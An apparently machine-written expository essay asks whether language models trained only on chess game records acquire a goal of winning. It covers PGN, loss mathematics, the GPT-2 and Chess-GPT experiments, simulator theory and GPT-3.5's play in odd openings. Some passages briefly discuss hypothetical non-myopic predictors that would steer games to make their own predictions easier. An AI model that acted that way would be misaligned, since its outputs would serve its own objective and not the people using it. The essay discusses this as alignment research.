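# Does predicting chess games give a model a goal or a model of winning?

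## Chess records, move prediction and what it means to have a goal

A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict how a text continues by training on a large body of text. Chess players have long recorded their games as text, and online chess sites now store billions of these records, so a researcher can train a language model on them alone. The model learns to predict the next move, and it can play a game if someone makes each predicted move on a board. These models can beat casual players. Some people think such a model tries to win, while others think it only continues a record the way similar records continue, and wins because it copies people who wanted to win.

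### From a game record to an opponent

Most game records use Portable Game Notation (PGN), a plain-text format that dates from 1993. A record has headers in square brackets, followed by the moves. Here is a short invented one:

```
[White "Anna"]
[Black "Ben"]
[WhiteElo "1450"]
[BlackElo "900"]
[Result "1-0"]

1. e4 e5 2. Bc4 Nc6 3. Qh5 Nf6 4. Qxf7# 1-0
```

Each square has a letter and a number. "Bc4" means that a bishop moves to c4, and a square with no piece letter, such as "e4", means a pawn move. An "x" marks a capture and "#" marks checkmate. "1-0" means White won, and "0-1" means Black won. Lichess, a free online chess site, publishes the *Rated Games Dataset*, which holds 7.14 billion games of standard chess in text form.

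To train a network on such records, a developer first splits them into small pieces called tokens. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) uses single characters as tokens, and 32 different characters are enough to write any game. At every point in a record, the network assigns a probability to each possible next token. Training then adjusts the network's weights so that the token that came next would have received a higher probability. In Anna's game, the right continuation after "4." is the queen's capture on f7. Had Anna overlooked the checkmate and pushed a pawn, the right continuation would have been the pawn move. This is called next-token prediction. A transcript-only model is a network that learns from game records in this way alone, with no engine to grade its moves and no reward for winning.

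To play chess, the network needs a little extra software that sends it the moves so far. The network then continues the text with one more move. *Watching a Language Model Learning Chess* (Stöckl, 2021) describes adding a word to the record as the same thing as making a move. The software adds the opponent's reply and sends the longer record back. It usually also has a rule for illegal moves, such as discarding them and requesting another move. The sampling temperature controls how strongly the choice favours the most probable move. When it is near zero, the program always takes that move.

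The network receives the text of the earlier moves, not a picture of the board. Those moves determine where every piece stands, but the network has to infer the position from them. It has learned to predict both White's and Black's moves, so it has no side of its own, and it plays Black only because the software prompts it for Black's moves.

### Ratings, engines, policies and values

An Elo rating is a number for playing strength. A player's expected score against an opponent is the probability of a win plus half the probability of a draw, and it depends only on the difference between the two ratings. For a player who is d points ahead, it is

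E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A rating lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 0.64, and a lead of 200 gives 0.76. In one game from Lichess' *standard chess games*, White was rated 1639 and Black 1403, so the formula gives White an expected score of about 0.80, and White won. Ratings only compare players who play in the same pool. Karvonen, in *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, mentions a common belief that Lichess ratings run a few hundred points above those of other sites, so a figure such as "1500 Elo" is hard to interpret without knowing which site it comes from.

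Stockfish is a conventional chess engine, much stronger than any human, that searches through possible continuations before it moves. Researchers use it as an opponent, often at reduced strength, and to evaluate positions. Karvonen puts its lowest setting, level 0, at roughly 1300 Elo. Lichess publishes Stockfish's evaluations of almost 395 million positions. Each evaluation is either a forced mate or a score in hundredths of a pawn, so a score of 311 is an advantage worth about three pawns.

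In the study of game-playing programs, a policy is a rule that gives a probability to each possible move in a position. A value is an estimate of how likely a player is to win from a position or after a particular move. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, outputs both. A transcript-only model outputs only a policy, although it may compute something like a value in the process of predicting a move.

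### Four things a chess predictor might have

Just before White's fourth move in Anna's game, White's queen on h5 and bishop on c4 both attack the pawn on f7, next to Black's king. Taking the pawn with the queen is checkmate, because the bishop protects the queen and the king has no safe square. If the bishop takes the pawn instead, it is only check. The king can move to e7, and Black's knight is still attacking White's queen.

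This is one of the best-known traps in chess, so a program could find the mate without any notion of a board, using only a table that counts which text usually follows "3. Qh5 Nf6 4." The table would fail if each side had first made a pointless pawn move at the edge of the board, because the text would be different but the mate would still be there. Karvonen's network is not a table of this kind. In a sample of 100 of its games, none still matched a game in the training data by the tenth turn, and nearly all its moves were legal.

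A network has a *board model* if it internally represents which piece stands on which square. Together with the rules, this determines which moves are possible. White has 43 legal moves in Anna's position, and a network with only a board model might give each the same probability, a little over 2 percent. Its moves would always be legal, but it would miss the mate 42 times out of 43.

If the network also has a *model of the players*, an internal representation of traits such as their strength, its prediction can change with the player. For a strong player it assigns nearly all the probability to the queen's capture, while for a beginner it moves some to the bishop's capture or to a retreat of the queen. It could do all this from statistics about which players make which moves on which boards, without representing that the queen's capture ends the game.

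A *model of winning* is an internal representation of what counts as a win, or of who is likely to win. A network can have such a model without using it to play well. For example, a chess teacher watching a pupil's game might see a checkmate and correctly predict that the pupil will miss it. The teacher's understanding of the position informs this prediction, even though the predicted move is bad. Similarly, a network could represent the mate but still assign the highest probability to a blunder if the earlier moves looked like those of a player who blunders.

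A *goal of winning* is a disposition to choose moves because they lead to a win, and it persists when the opponents, openings and obstacles change. A system with this goal would play the mate even if White's earlier moves had been foolish, and if Black had blocked the mate, it would look for another way to win. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed stricter criteria for goals, but even under this working definition a single good move proves little, because the counting table, the predictor with a good model of strong players and the system with a goal of winning all play the queen to f7.

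A system can have a later item of the four without having all the earlier ones. Stockfish, for example, evaluates positions and picks its moves by those evaluations, but has no model of its opponent. The order is still useful for a network that learned from human games, because it is easy to mistake evidence of an earlier item for evidence of a later one.

### The GPT-2 experiments of 2020

The argument over whether such programs try to win is about as old as the programs. In late 2019 the blogger Scott Alexander asked the writer Gwern Branwen whether GPT-2, a language model OpenAI had released that year, could learn chess from game records. Branwen passed the idea to a collaborator, Shawn Presser, who had a playable version within a week. Alexander described the result in *A Very Unlikely Chess Game* (Slate Star Codex, January 2020).

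Alexander, who says he plays once every couple of years, beat the program in 26 moves. On move 13 it moved its queen to a5, where White's queen took it. A reader who analysed the game pointed out that a queen on a5 often gives check to a white king on its home square. Here White had castled, and its queen stood on the king's home square. So the program had played a move that works in many similar games but immediately lost its queen in this one. It still played better than random. Alexander had earlier mistakenly loaded a test version that made random moves, and he found that the trained version, unlike that one, moved pieces out of danger and captured undefended pieces. Stronger players were less impressed. One, rated 2000 to 2100, reported that the program held up for a dozen moves in a standard opening, but that after an eccentric first move the game was effectively over by move 10 or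 12.

In the comments, a reader called Gurkenglas argued that the program wasn't competing at all. It was predicting how the game would continue, so if its opponent blundered, it might predict a game between two blunderers and play accordingly. Doctor Mist replied: "How would you tell the two apart?" The people in the training games had presumably been trying to win, so a good prediction would often be a good move too. Tim Martin answered that a system that is trying to win gets better at winning, as AlphaZero did, whereas GPT-2 would always play like its data. Martin's answer confuses having a goal with continuing to learn. A copy of AlphaZero no longer improves once its training has stopped, but nobody would conclude that it has stopped playing to win. The thread therefore didn't answer Doctor Mist's question, which was the right one to ask.

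Later in 2020, Noever, Ciolino and Kalin published a larger version of the same experiment, *The Chess Transformer*. They trained a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters (the adjustable weights of a network) on 2.8 million games, many of them between players rated above 2000. The model produced recognisable openings and played better early in a game than later. About a tenth of its moves were illegal and had to be filtered out by software. The paper also mentions an Elo rank of 2,637, which would be grandmaster strength, but this seems to describe the ratings in the game texts that the model generated, not its results against opponents. The higher-rated player won 70.9 percent of those generated games. This is weak evidence that the model grasped what ratings mean, because the training lines could carry the ratings and the result side by side at the front, and the model could have learned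 the connection from those without learning any chess.

These programs were weak, which made it easy to dismiss the question of goals. Stöckl found in 2021 that similar models averaged only a few legal moves in a row when continuing from a position reached by ten random moves. In one complicated middlegame, a model produced a recapture on a file where no capture was legal.

In September 2023, Carlini reported in *Playing chess with large language models* that a general-purpose OpenAI model played chess well. A few months later, Karvonen trained a network with 50 million parameters, about a fifteenth the size of the Chess Transformer, on 16 million Lichess games. Of its moves, 99.8 percent were legal, and it had a 64 percent win rate against Stockfish level 0.

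### Two claims about goals

People in this debate confuse two claims. The first is that prediction training logically implies a goal. On this view, a network that predicts game records well must be trying to win, because the players were. The second is that a particular network happens to have such a goal after training. Noever and colleagues move from the first claim towards the second when they write that GPT-2 had worked out how to "maximize rewards". Their training lowered the model's prediction error on game records and involved no rewards. They did not test whether the finished network pursued anything.

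The first claim is false, as a real network shows. Karvonen's work builds on a study by Li and colleagues, who trained a language model on records of Othello, a simpler board game. They generated most of their data by choosing legal moves at random. The best prediction for such records gives every legal move the same probability, so favouring winning moves would make the predictions worse. The model learned to play legal moves and developed an internal representation of the board. Prediction training can therefore succeed, and even produce a model of the board, when the records contain no pattern of playing to win.

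One could limit the implication to games like human chess, where the moves are not random and the players care about the result. It would then depend on the players' aims rather than on the method of training. Lichess also publishes more than 36 million games of antichess, a variant in which a player can win by losing all their pieces. The same network, trained in the same way on those records, would learn to give its queen away. Even for ordinary chess, one would still have to show that a model that predicts people with a goal has that goal itself. A chess teacher can predict a pupil's blunder without sharing the pupil's goal of winning the game.

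None of this bears on the second claim, because training rewards a network for its predictions regardless of how it computes them. One way to predict a strong player's move is to work out which moves win, and a network that learned to do this might keep doing it in positions unlike any in its training data. A network could in principle develop a goal of winning without being told to win, since networks can learn other things about chess that nobody told them. Alexander wrote in 2020 that GPT-2 had no concept of chess or of two-dimensional space, reasoning that nobody had given it one, but Karvonen later found a representation of the board inside a network trained only on the text of games. Whether a given network has developed a goal of winning is an empirical question.

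## What training on game records rewards

Training on game records adjusts a network's weights to lower the cross-entropy loss. Each token in a record adds the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave it, measured in nats. A probability of 1 adds nothing, a probability of one half adds 0.69 nats, and the penalty grows without limit as the probability nears zero. The calculation does not include the quality of a move, and it includes the result of the game only as a few more characters to predict. The predictions that minimise the loss can be calculated exactly, and they differ from those of a network that always favours the best move.

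### The lowest possible loss

Suppose that many games share the same moves up to some point. Let q(m) be the proportion of them in which the move m comes next, and p(m) the probability that the network gives to m. The network's average loss at this point is

L(p) = −Σ q(m) log p(m),

where the sum runs over the possible moves. A network that outputs the true proportions has the loss L(q) = −Σ q(m) log q(m). This is the entropy of the players' choices, a measure of how unpredictable they are. To see that no network can do better, subtract one loss from the other:

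L(q) − L(p) = Σ q(m) log( p(m) / q(m) ).

The logarithm of a number x is never greater than x − 1, and the two are equal only when x is 1. Therefore

L(q) − L(p) ≤ Σ q(m) ( p(m) / q(m) − 1 ) = Σ p(m) − Σ q(m) ≤ 0,

because the q(m) add up to 1 and the p(m) cannot add up to more than that. So the loss is lowest when the network's probabilities equal the true proportions, and any other output costs something extra. The extra cost is known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, use it to measure how far a network falls short of the best possible predictor.

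Statisticians call a scoring rule strictly proper if only the true probabilities get the best expected score. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Shao, Meng and colleagues, 2024) shows how this property carries over from single forecasts to text. Karvonen's network predicts one character at a time, so its probability for "Qxf7#" is the product of five probabilities, each for one character given everything before it. The logarithm turns the product into a sum of five losses, and each is lowest when the prediction for that character matches the true proportion. The Brier score, which Shao and colleagues also use to train language models, uses squared errors and has the same optimum. A rule that counted only correct first guesses would not be strictly proper, because it would give the same score to a network that put 51 percent on the mate as to one that put 99 percent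 on it.

The true proportions are those across all the games that such players might have played, but a developer has only a sample. *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) explains that a network gets the lowest possible loss on a finite set of records by reproducing the frequencies in that set. If a sequence of moves occurs only once, this means giving 100 percent probability to the move that followed it. Karvonen's network had about three weights for every game in its training data, so it could not memorise them all. A network of that size has to lower its loss mainly by finding regularities that hold across many games.

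### Averaging over players

How often a move follows depends on who is playing. A transcript-only model may get no names or ratings, but the moves themselves carry some information about the players. If players fall into types, the probability of the next move is

P(move | history) = Σ P(player type | history) × P(move | position, type),

where the sum runs over the types. One factor is the probability of each type in view of the game so far, and the other is how often players of that type make the move in this position. The formula treats the earlier moves as irrelevant except for what they reveal about the player. That is only roughly true, since someone in the middle of a plan is likely to continue it.

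Take Anna's position again, where the queen can capture on f7 with mate. Suppose that half the players who reach it are beginners, who find the mate 60 percent of the time, and half are experts, who find it 98 percent of the time. If the network cannot tell which kind of player it has in front of it, the best prediction for the mate is

0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.98 = 0.79.

If we treat all the other moves as a single outcome for simplicity, the average loss is −0.79 log p − 0.21 log(1 − p), where p is the probability the network assigns to the mate.

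| Probability given to the mate | Average loss in nats |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 |
| 60% | 0.60 |
| 79% | 0.51 |
| 98% | 0.84 |
| 99% | 0.98 |
| 100% | unlimited |

A network that put 99 percent on the mate would be right to do so if the aim were to win. As a prediction it is worse than a coin toss, because in 21 games out of 100 the player does something else and the network pays 4.6 nats for it. Reinforcement learning on won games would push the probability of the mate towards 100 percent. Training on records pushes it up to 79 percent and then, if it goes higher, pushes it back down. (A program that always takes the most probable move will still play the mate every time, but that depends on how someone runs the network afterwards.)

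There is also something to gain from working out who is playing. If the network could tell beginners from experts with certainty, it would predict 60 percent for one group and 98 percent for the other, and its average loss would fall from 0.51 to 0.39. Earlier moves make this partly possible. Suppose that White has already given away a piece, and that beginners do this four times as often as experts in such a position. By Bayes' rule, the odds that White is a beginner go from even to four to one, or 80 percent. The best prediction for the mate is now

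0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.98 = 0.676,

or about 68 percent. After four-to-one evidence in the other direction it would be about 90 percent. Missing a mate is stronger evidence still, because beginners do it 40 percent of the time and experts only 2 percent. If White misses this one and gets another chance later, the best prediction drops to 62 percent, even though the position is just as winning as before. This is Gurkenglas's remark of 2020 in numbers: a good predictor should expect more blunders from someone who has already blundered. It applies equally when the earlier blunders are the network's own, since the record looks the same whoever chose the moves.

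A network can learn to do this without anyone telling it about types of player. Genewein and colleagues describe a general training process that repeatedly draws a source, such as a coin with an unknown bias, generates a sequence from it, and adjusts the network to predict the sequence. The best predictor averages the predictions from all the sources, giving more influence to those that better fit the sequence so far. If every coin bias is equally likely, then after s heads in n tosses this predictor gives the next toss a probability of (s + 1)/(n + 2) of landing heads. Earlier experiments cited in the paper found that small networks come close to the best predictor on simple sources. The networks do so by updating their internal activations as the sequence goes on, while their weights stay fixed. Others have found signs that networks infer chess players' skill in this way.

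Genewein and colleagues give two conditions for the mathematics to hold. The network must be able to represent the ideal predictor, and training must reach it. Real networks satisfy neither condition fully. For instance, a perfect predictor of legal games would make no illegal moves, but Karvonen's network made a few. The formula therefore describes the target of training, which a real network only approaches.

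*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) analyses a simpler case for networks trained on Lichess games. Its theory assumes that every player is equally likely to have made any given move, so the best prediction is the average of all the players' move probabilities. This leaves out what a game's earlier moves reveal about its players, and the paper notes that weighting players by such evidence might change its results. Its experiments, however, come close to the pure case of predicting games, because the networks saw each game's moves and outcome, with no ratings or reward.

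The outcome is part of the text, so the network has to predict it too. After a checkmate this is easy, because whoever moved last has won. After a resignation the moves just stop, and the network will predict "1-0" or "0-1" better if it can tell from the position who was losing. Giving the two results equal probability would add 0.69 nats to the loss, about as much as one uncertain move. Training therefore gives a direct, if small, reward for having a model of winning, but none for winning itself. In a hopeless position, a network that overestimated the losing player's chances would have a higher loss than one that predicted defeat.

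### Both sides of the board

If a network that predicts chess games has a goal of winning, it is unclear which side the goal favors, because training scores the network on both players' moves. In Anna's game, predicting her mate counts the same as predicting the knight move by which Ben allowed it. The loser of a decisive game makes about half the moves, so about half of what the network learns from such games is how losing players move.

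A network whose outputs always favoured White would put too much probability on bad moves by Black, so its loss would be higher whenever Black played well. This is a good reason to think that training on game records would not produce a fixed preference for one colour.

The fact that a model predicts both players' moves is a much weaker argument against a goal that changes sides with each turn than against a goal of winning for one side. When AlphaZero played against itself, a single network chose moves for both White and Black, and at each turn the program looked for a win for the side to move. Few people would take this as a sign that AlphaZero had no goal. A model trained only on game transcripts could in principle represent the aim of whichever side is to move in a similar way.

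The losers' moves are a bigger problem for this idea than the change of colours. A network that sought the best result for each side in turn, using all its chess knowledge, would give nearly all its probability to the mate in Anna's position and incur a loss of 0.98 nats. But it could combine this aim with an estimate of the player's ability. It could give each move m a probability proportional to exp(β v(m)), where v(m) is the chance of winning after the move and β measures the player's strength. When β is zero, all moves are equally likely, and as β grows, the probability concentrates on the best move. As Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) explain in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, researchers who try to infer people's goals from their behaviour often assume that people choose in this way.

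Anna has 43 legal moves. Suppose the mate wins with certainty and each of the other 42 moves leaves White with an even chance. Then a β of about 8.3 gives the mate a probability of 60 percent, and a β of about 15.3 gives it 98 percent. A network that worked out which moves win and then applied this formula with an equal mixture of the two strengths would give the mate 79 percent, which is the prediction that minimizes the loss.

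Such a network would look for another win if Black had blocked the mate, which is some evidence that it has a goal of winning. Nate Soares's behavioural notion of wanting, which depends on whether a system steers towards an outcome past obstacles, might include it. But its play would get worse whenever the record suggested a weaker player, even with a simple win on the board. It would also predict badly in games where people are not trying to win, such as a parent's game against a small child, until it learned to treat these differently. As a network learns more of these exceptions, the aim of winning becomes one of many facts about the players that it uses to predict moves.

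### The case for purposes inside the predictor

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, argued in 2023 that a network that copies people can learn more than shallow habits, because predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. Someone who invents a nonsense word can choose any word, while a predictor does well only if it gave that word a high probability. If a list shows a large number followed by its two prime factors, its author only had to multiply them, but the predictor has to factor the number. A person may also have spent hours on a passage that the network must predict in one pass through a fixed number of layers.

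A grandmaster can think for half an hour about one move, and the network has to predict it immediately. Even a beginner's moves can be harder to predict than to imitate. A beginner can miss a mate by looking at the other side of the board. To predict that mistake well, it helps to see the mate and estimate how easy it is to overlook, and the beginner did neither. So the loss rewards chess knowledge beyond what the players had, and training on weak games doesn't limit how well the network can understand those games.

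A critic in the discussion that followed accepted this conclusion but objected to part of the reasoning, arguing that what would score best in principle is weak evidence of what a system with limited resources will learn. The most efficient way to predict a systematic error is often to run the process that causes it, and nobody can predict random errors. In the mate-in-one example, 0.39 of the 0.51 nats of loss would remain even if the network knew each player's type, so about three quarters of the loss comes from choices that the example treats as random.

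Yudkowsky's argument is about the predictor's ability, and it gives little reason to think the predictor has a goal of winning. He compared the predictor to an actress playing a character prone to mistakes. She has to understand the mistakes, but she need not be prone to them herself. By the same reasoning, she could play someone desperate to win without caring about the game. Yudkowsky also thought it would be surprising if such networks ended up thinking as humans do, which makes it harder to assume that they adopt the aims of the people they predict.

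*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) provides a better basis for the argument about aims. People write for reasons, so a network that predicts their writing can do better by inferring what they believe and want. Andreas claims that language models sometimes form partial representations of an author's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these representations then affect the text the models produce.

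To show how this might happen, Andreas invented an encyclopedia with three kinds of author. One kind believes a set of statements A, another believes a different set B, and the third believes everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article is a list of ten statements by one author. He trained a small recurrent network on 10,000 articles without author labels. After five statements, a simple classifier could identify the kind of author from the network's activations with 98 percent accuracy. When he set the network's starting state to the average for authors of kind A, 89 percent of what it generated fitted that kind of author. The network had learned to distinguish the kinds of author because this helped it predict the next statement, just as the kind of chess player helps to predict the next move.

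He also describes a case with real text, in which researchers trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without the star ratings. The activity of one neuron alone distinguished favourable reviews from unfavourable ones with 92 percent accuracy, and fixing it at an extreme value changed the tone of the reviews the network wrote.

Chess seems to suit this argument well because the players' purpose is simple, nearly all of them share it, and it explains an enormous number of moves. Zhang and colleagues note that after about move 15, a game has very likely reached a position that their data covers poorly. A list of typical replies is little use there, but the rules and the aim of checkmate still help predict moves in every position. As a general reason to expect this, Armstrong and Mindermann mention that a description of someone's goal is usually much shorter than a description of everything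 they do.

The definition of checkmate fits in a sentence, but finding a good move from it may require searching thousands of continuations. Andreas points out that standard planning methods use branching search with no fixed limit, which a network of fixed depth cannot reproduce in general. The network could therefore use methods that are short to state but slow to run, or a large stock of patterns that are quick to apply. We have to find out by experiment which lowers the loss more for a given number of weights and layers.

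The encyclopedia's authors had different beliefs, so the network had to infer those beliefs anew for each article. Chess players differ in strength and style, but almost all of them want to win. A network trained on their games can therefore build that aim into its weights once, instead of inferring it from the opening moves of each game. This makes the aim harder to find as a separate representation, and makes it look more like the network's own.

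Gwern Branwen, whose conversation with Alexander had led to the first GPT-2 chess program, discussed Karvonen's network online in terms of reinforcement learning. Branwen argued that a predictor can be thought of as a system that acts to maximise its predictive reward, so it learns about the world only as far as this improves its predictions. It need not track a detail of the position that never affects which move comes next. Branwen's example was that a chess model need not represent what does not help to win games, and he mentioned MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns by playing. This is true of MuZero, but a model trained only on transcripts has to represent anything that affects what people play, including a popular but bad opening trap. It can also omit a winning idea so deep that no one in the data ever finds it.

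Branwen also expected such networks to learn some planning. Work on game-playing programs had shown a smooth trade-off between more training and more search during play, which suggests that training can build some of the benefits of search into a network. Language models can likewise learn to give immediate answers that another model reached by reasoning step by step. The other participant in the exchange thought that move predictors never calculate and rely only on something like intuition. Branwen replied that an experiment could easily miss planning if the network was too small or the methods for inspecting it were too weak. Even if Branwen was right, planning to predict moves differs from planning to win. A network might look several moves ahead to predict a strong player's move, but fewer moves ahead to predict a weak player's.

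### The predictor and the players

In 2022 the pseudonymous writer janus distinguished a network that predicts text, called a simulator, from the characters and processes that appear in the text, called simulacra. The simulator is like the laws of physics. When a student fails an algebra exam, those laws govern every movement of the pen, but the student is the one who is bad at algebra. When a network continues a story about a smuggler, the smuggler is the one who wants to cross the border, and the same network would just as readily continue a story about the border guard.

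janus concluded from this that a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any aim and any level of skill, up to the model's own limits. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) consider this basically right in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. A model that gets better at predicting chess games therefore doesn't have to play better, and might only imitate beginners more convincingly.

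During training, the network never plays the moves it predicts. If it gives a 90 percent probability to Anna's queen retreating, the record still continues with the mate. A prediction cannot lead to a better position, so training cannot reward it for doing so. The network also cannot make later moves easier to predict. A program with the goal of scoring well on its predictions might steer a game towards positions with only one legal move, where the next move is certain. Training on fixed records gives the network no practice at this and no reward for it. Hubinger and colleagues call a predictor myopic if it makes each output the best prediction available and does not choose early outputs to make later ones easier to predict.

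A network that is myopic in this sense can still look ahead in the game. Looking three moves ahead may help it predict a player who does the same. Training also shapes the computations at early moves so that they help with later ones, since a modern language model can reuse its earlier activations when it reaches a later token. However, training does not reward a move for its consequences.

The distinction between simulator and simulacra is clearest for a network trained on many kinds of text. Its training data includes characters with many different aims, and we can watch it switch between them. In chess records, almost every player is trying to win. On ordinary games, a network that tries to win for the side to move will therefore look much like one that only predicts players who are trying to win. The two would be easier to tell apart if the training data also included antichess, in which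 players try to lose their pieces. A good predictor would then have to infer from the record which game was being played and adjust its predictions, which would give us better reason to attribute the aim to the players rather than to the network.

Janus's thesis is about what a predictor can do if training has produced what the loss rewards, but it does not show that training has done so. Hubinger and colleagues list many things that a capable language model might be on the inside, including a loose collection of heuristics, a simulator that picks from a repertoire of people, an agent that tries to minimise its own loss, and a predictive model of the world. Only some of these have goals. They favour the predictive model as a working assumption and give reasons for it, but they do not derive it from the loss.

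A later version of janus's idea has the same gap. *The Persona Selection Model*, by Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), proposes that language models learn to simulate many characters in their first round of training on text, and that further training brings out one of them, the assistant that people talk to. A transcript-only model gets only the first round, so no further training brings out a single character. The paper leaves open whether this account is complete, and in particular whether a model might have some agency apart from the character. For a chess network, the corresponding question is whether it has any aim apart from those of the players.

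In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), Scott Alexander argues that the training method cannot answer questions like this, and he rejects the kind of reasoning behind his own 2020 remark that GPT-2 had no concept of chess. Evolution shaped people to survive and reproduce, but someone doing a sum is not thinking about reproduction. Many neuroscientists also believe that the brain learns largely by predicting its next sensory input. That does not mean people only predict. In the same way, "next-token predictor" describes how a network was trained and leaves open what it does inside.

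His main example comes from research at Anthropic on how a language model predicts line breaks in text, a plain case of next-token prediction. The model kept track of the line's length with curved, helical shapes in a six-dimensional space and compared lengths by rotating these shapes, rather than relying only on which tokens often come before a line break. This method would have been hard to guess from the training objective.

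Alexander's argument shows that a chess network trained only to predict could still have a goal, but it doesn't support the claim that the network has one. If evolution could produce creatures with aims other than reproduction, then training for prediction might produce a network that aims to win, but it might just as well produce one with some other aim or with none. The comparison is also weaker than it looks, because evolution selected among creatures whose actions had consequences for them, whereas the transcript-only model has never made a move that changed a game in its training data.

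### Many algorithms with the same output

Four networks could all give the mate a probability of 79 percent in Anna's position and 68 percent after the earlier blunder, but arrive at those numbers differently. The first has learned that a queen and a bishop aimed at f7 usually lead to a capture there, though less often in games with undefended pieces. The second keeps separate statistics for beginners and experts and mixes them. The third finds the winning move, then lowers its probability according to how strong the player seems. The fourth has the goal of predicting well and reasons its way to the same numbers. Their losses are identical, so which network training produces depends on other factors, such as the shape of the network, the order of the data and the path the weights take during training.

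Armstrong and Mindermann proved a general result of this kind. They split behaviour into a goal and a planner, which is any rule that turns goals into actions. They showed that even someone who knows exactly what a person would do in every situation can't recover the person's goal without assuming something about the planner. This is because, for any behaviour and any goal, there is a planner that produces that behaviour from that goal. The proof uses a planner that ignores the goal and always outputs the behaviour.

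Choosing the simplest explanation does not rule out such tricks. If "Anna wants to win and picks the moves that help" explains her play, so does "Anna wants to lose and picks the moves that help least", which is hardly longer. We reject the second explanation for human players because we know a good deal about people from outside their games. We have no such knowledge about a network trained only on chess. This is a reason to examine its internal workings, where the third of our four networks would compute which moves win and the first would not.

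Even that may not give a unique answer. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough that they could check every candidate explanation. One network computed XOR, a function of two inputs that outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1. This can be done in several ways, for example by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or by checking separately for each of the two cases in which the inputs differ. The researchers tested two candidate algorithms against the network's internal states, in part by changing those states and observing the output. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, each in more than one place in the network. A perfect match between an algorithm and a network therefore does not by itself rule out a different algorithm. A chess network is much larger and does a richer task, so its algorithm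 may be easier or harder to identify.

The four chess networks could still behave differently in practice. The loss weights each history by how often it occurs in the data, so histories that never occur have no effect on it. Hubinger and colleagues warn that if we know only that a model learned to predict, it could show "arbitrary behavior off-distribution". For example, White might open with ten absurd moves that Black fails to punish, and then have a mate in one of a kind that no game in the data contains. The network that relies on familiar patterns may miss the mate, while the network that finds winning moves may detect it but still give it a low probability, because ten absurd moves suggest a very weak player. If the second network then plays something else, an observer who sees only the move could not tell which of the two networks made it.

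## How general language models play when a game turns strange

In September 2023 OpenAI released GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a language model meant for writing English, and people soon discovered that it could also play chess. Carlini, a casual player, connected it to Lichess within days and lost to it. The model played well enough to be worth testing in games unlike those in its training data.

### Strong play from a record of grandmasters

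Carlini's program gave the model a PGN header followed by the moves so far. The header described a drawn game between two elite players, Garry Kasparov, rated 2900, and Magnus Carlsen, rated 2800. Carlini thought the names and ratings made little difference, but did not test this. Acher (2023), in *Debunking the Chessboard*, compared two headers and estimated the model's rating at 1742 with one and 1752 with the other. Both headers described elite players, so the comparison doesn't show what effect a beginner's header would have had.

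Carlini saw no illegal moves among at least a few thousand. Acher ran 439 games against Stockfish and found that 0.3 percent of the model's 23,066 outputs were not legal moves. Most of these were the result "1-0", a win for White. The model produced it in 48 games as Black. Acher checked the positions with Stockfish and found that White had a forced mate in 19 of those games and was more than five pawns ahead in another 25. This looks like a player resigning. Both headers already gave the result as "1-0", so the model only had to predict when such a game would stop, not who would win. Even so, its timing suggests that it had some model of winning.

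Another error occurred because Carlini's program didn't put a space after the opponent's move. When a coworker castled kingside, written "O-O", the model added "-O" instead of making its own move. This changed the coworker's move to "O-O-O", or queenside castling.

Carlini also tested the model on Lichess puzzles, which are positions from real games where the solver has to find the best moves. The puzzle database gives only the position, but the model needed the moves that led to it, so Carlini matched several thousand puzzles with their original games. A single wrong or illegal move counted as a failure. Lichess rates puzzles by how often people solve them, and Carlini plotted the model's success on puzzles rated from 400 to 2400. The puzzles it failed were not always the ones people find hard. It solved a puzzle rated 2600, in which the queen makes a capture that seems to lose the queen,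 but it failed some trivial ones, including one where it only had to push a pawn and pushed the wrong one.

### The double Bongcloud

Chess players have a joke opening called the Bongcloud, in which White moves the king out on the second move. This blocks White's own pieces and exposes the king, and a player who wanted to win as Black would simply develop normally. Carlini gave the model the same grandmaster header and these moves:

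```
1. e4 e5
2. Ke2          (end of the prompt)
       Ke7      (the model's continuation)
```

The model brought out its own king, which is one of the worst replies available. Carlini guessed that people who play the Bongcloud are usually not serious, and that their opponents often join in. Carlsen and Hikaru Nakamura, another top grandmaster, once both brought out their kings this way in a game against each other. The header may have made this reply more likely, because it named Carlsen and gave the result as a draw.

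The model probably hadn't lost track of the board, since only three moves had been played, and it was probably strong enough to find a normal developing move. So 2...Ke7 is fairly direct evidence that the model plays what usually comes next, even when it could easily play something better. However, this is only one prompt, and people who very much like to win also play 2...Ke7 for fun, though they would normally stop joking once the game became dangerous.

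A commenter on *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT*, a forum post, described a game against a website that ran the model. White's king walked from e2 to h3, and Black's king copied each step, ending on h6. White then gave check with a pawn and delivered mate with a knight on move 9. Black had several chances to punish White's king and took none of them, so the model does not seem to have been playing to win.

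The model did not copy every kind of bad play. Acher had it play 61 games against a program that chose its moves at random. In the 45 games where the model made no illegal moves, it won 44 and drew one, in an average of 14 moves. If the model was predicting a game between two blunderers, as Gurkenglas had suggested in 2020, the effect was too small to make it lose any of them. Most beginners would also beat a random mover, though, so the model could have played well below its best and still won. The Bongcloud is different because people customarily answer it with the same joke, and the model had probably learned the custom.

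### The same position by a different route

Carlini's other test reused the puzzles but changed the moves leading to each position. A program called proofgame can find a legal sequence of moves that reaches a given position, but these sequences tend to be absurd. In one, a player loses the queen to a pawn while trying to promote a pawn to a knight, and then gives the knight away. With such sequences in place of the real games, the model solved only about half as many puzzles.

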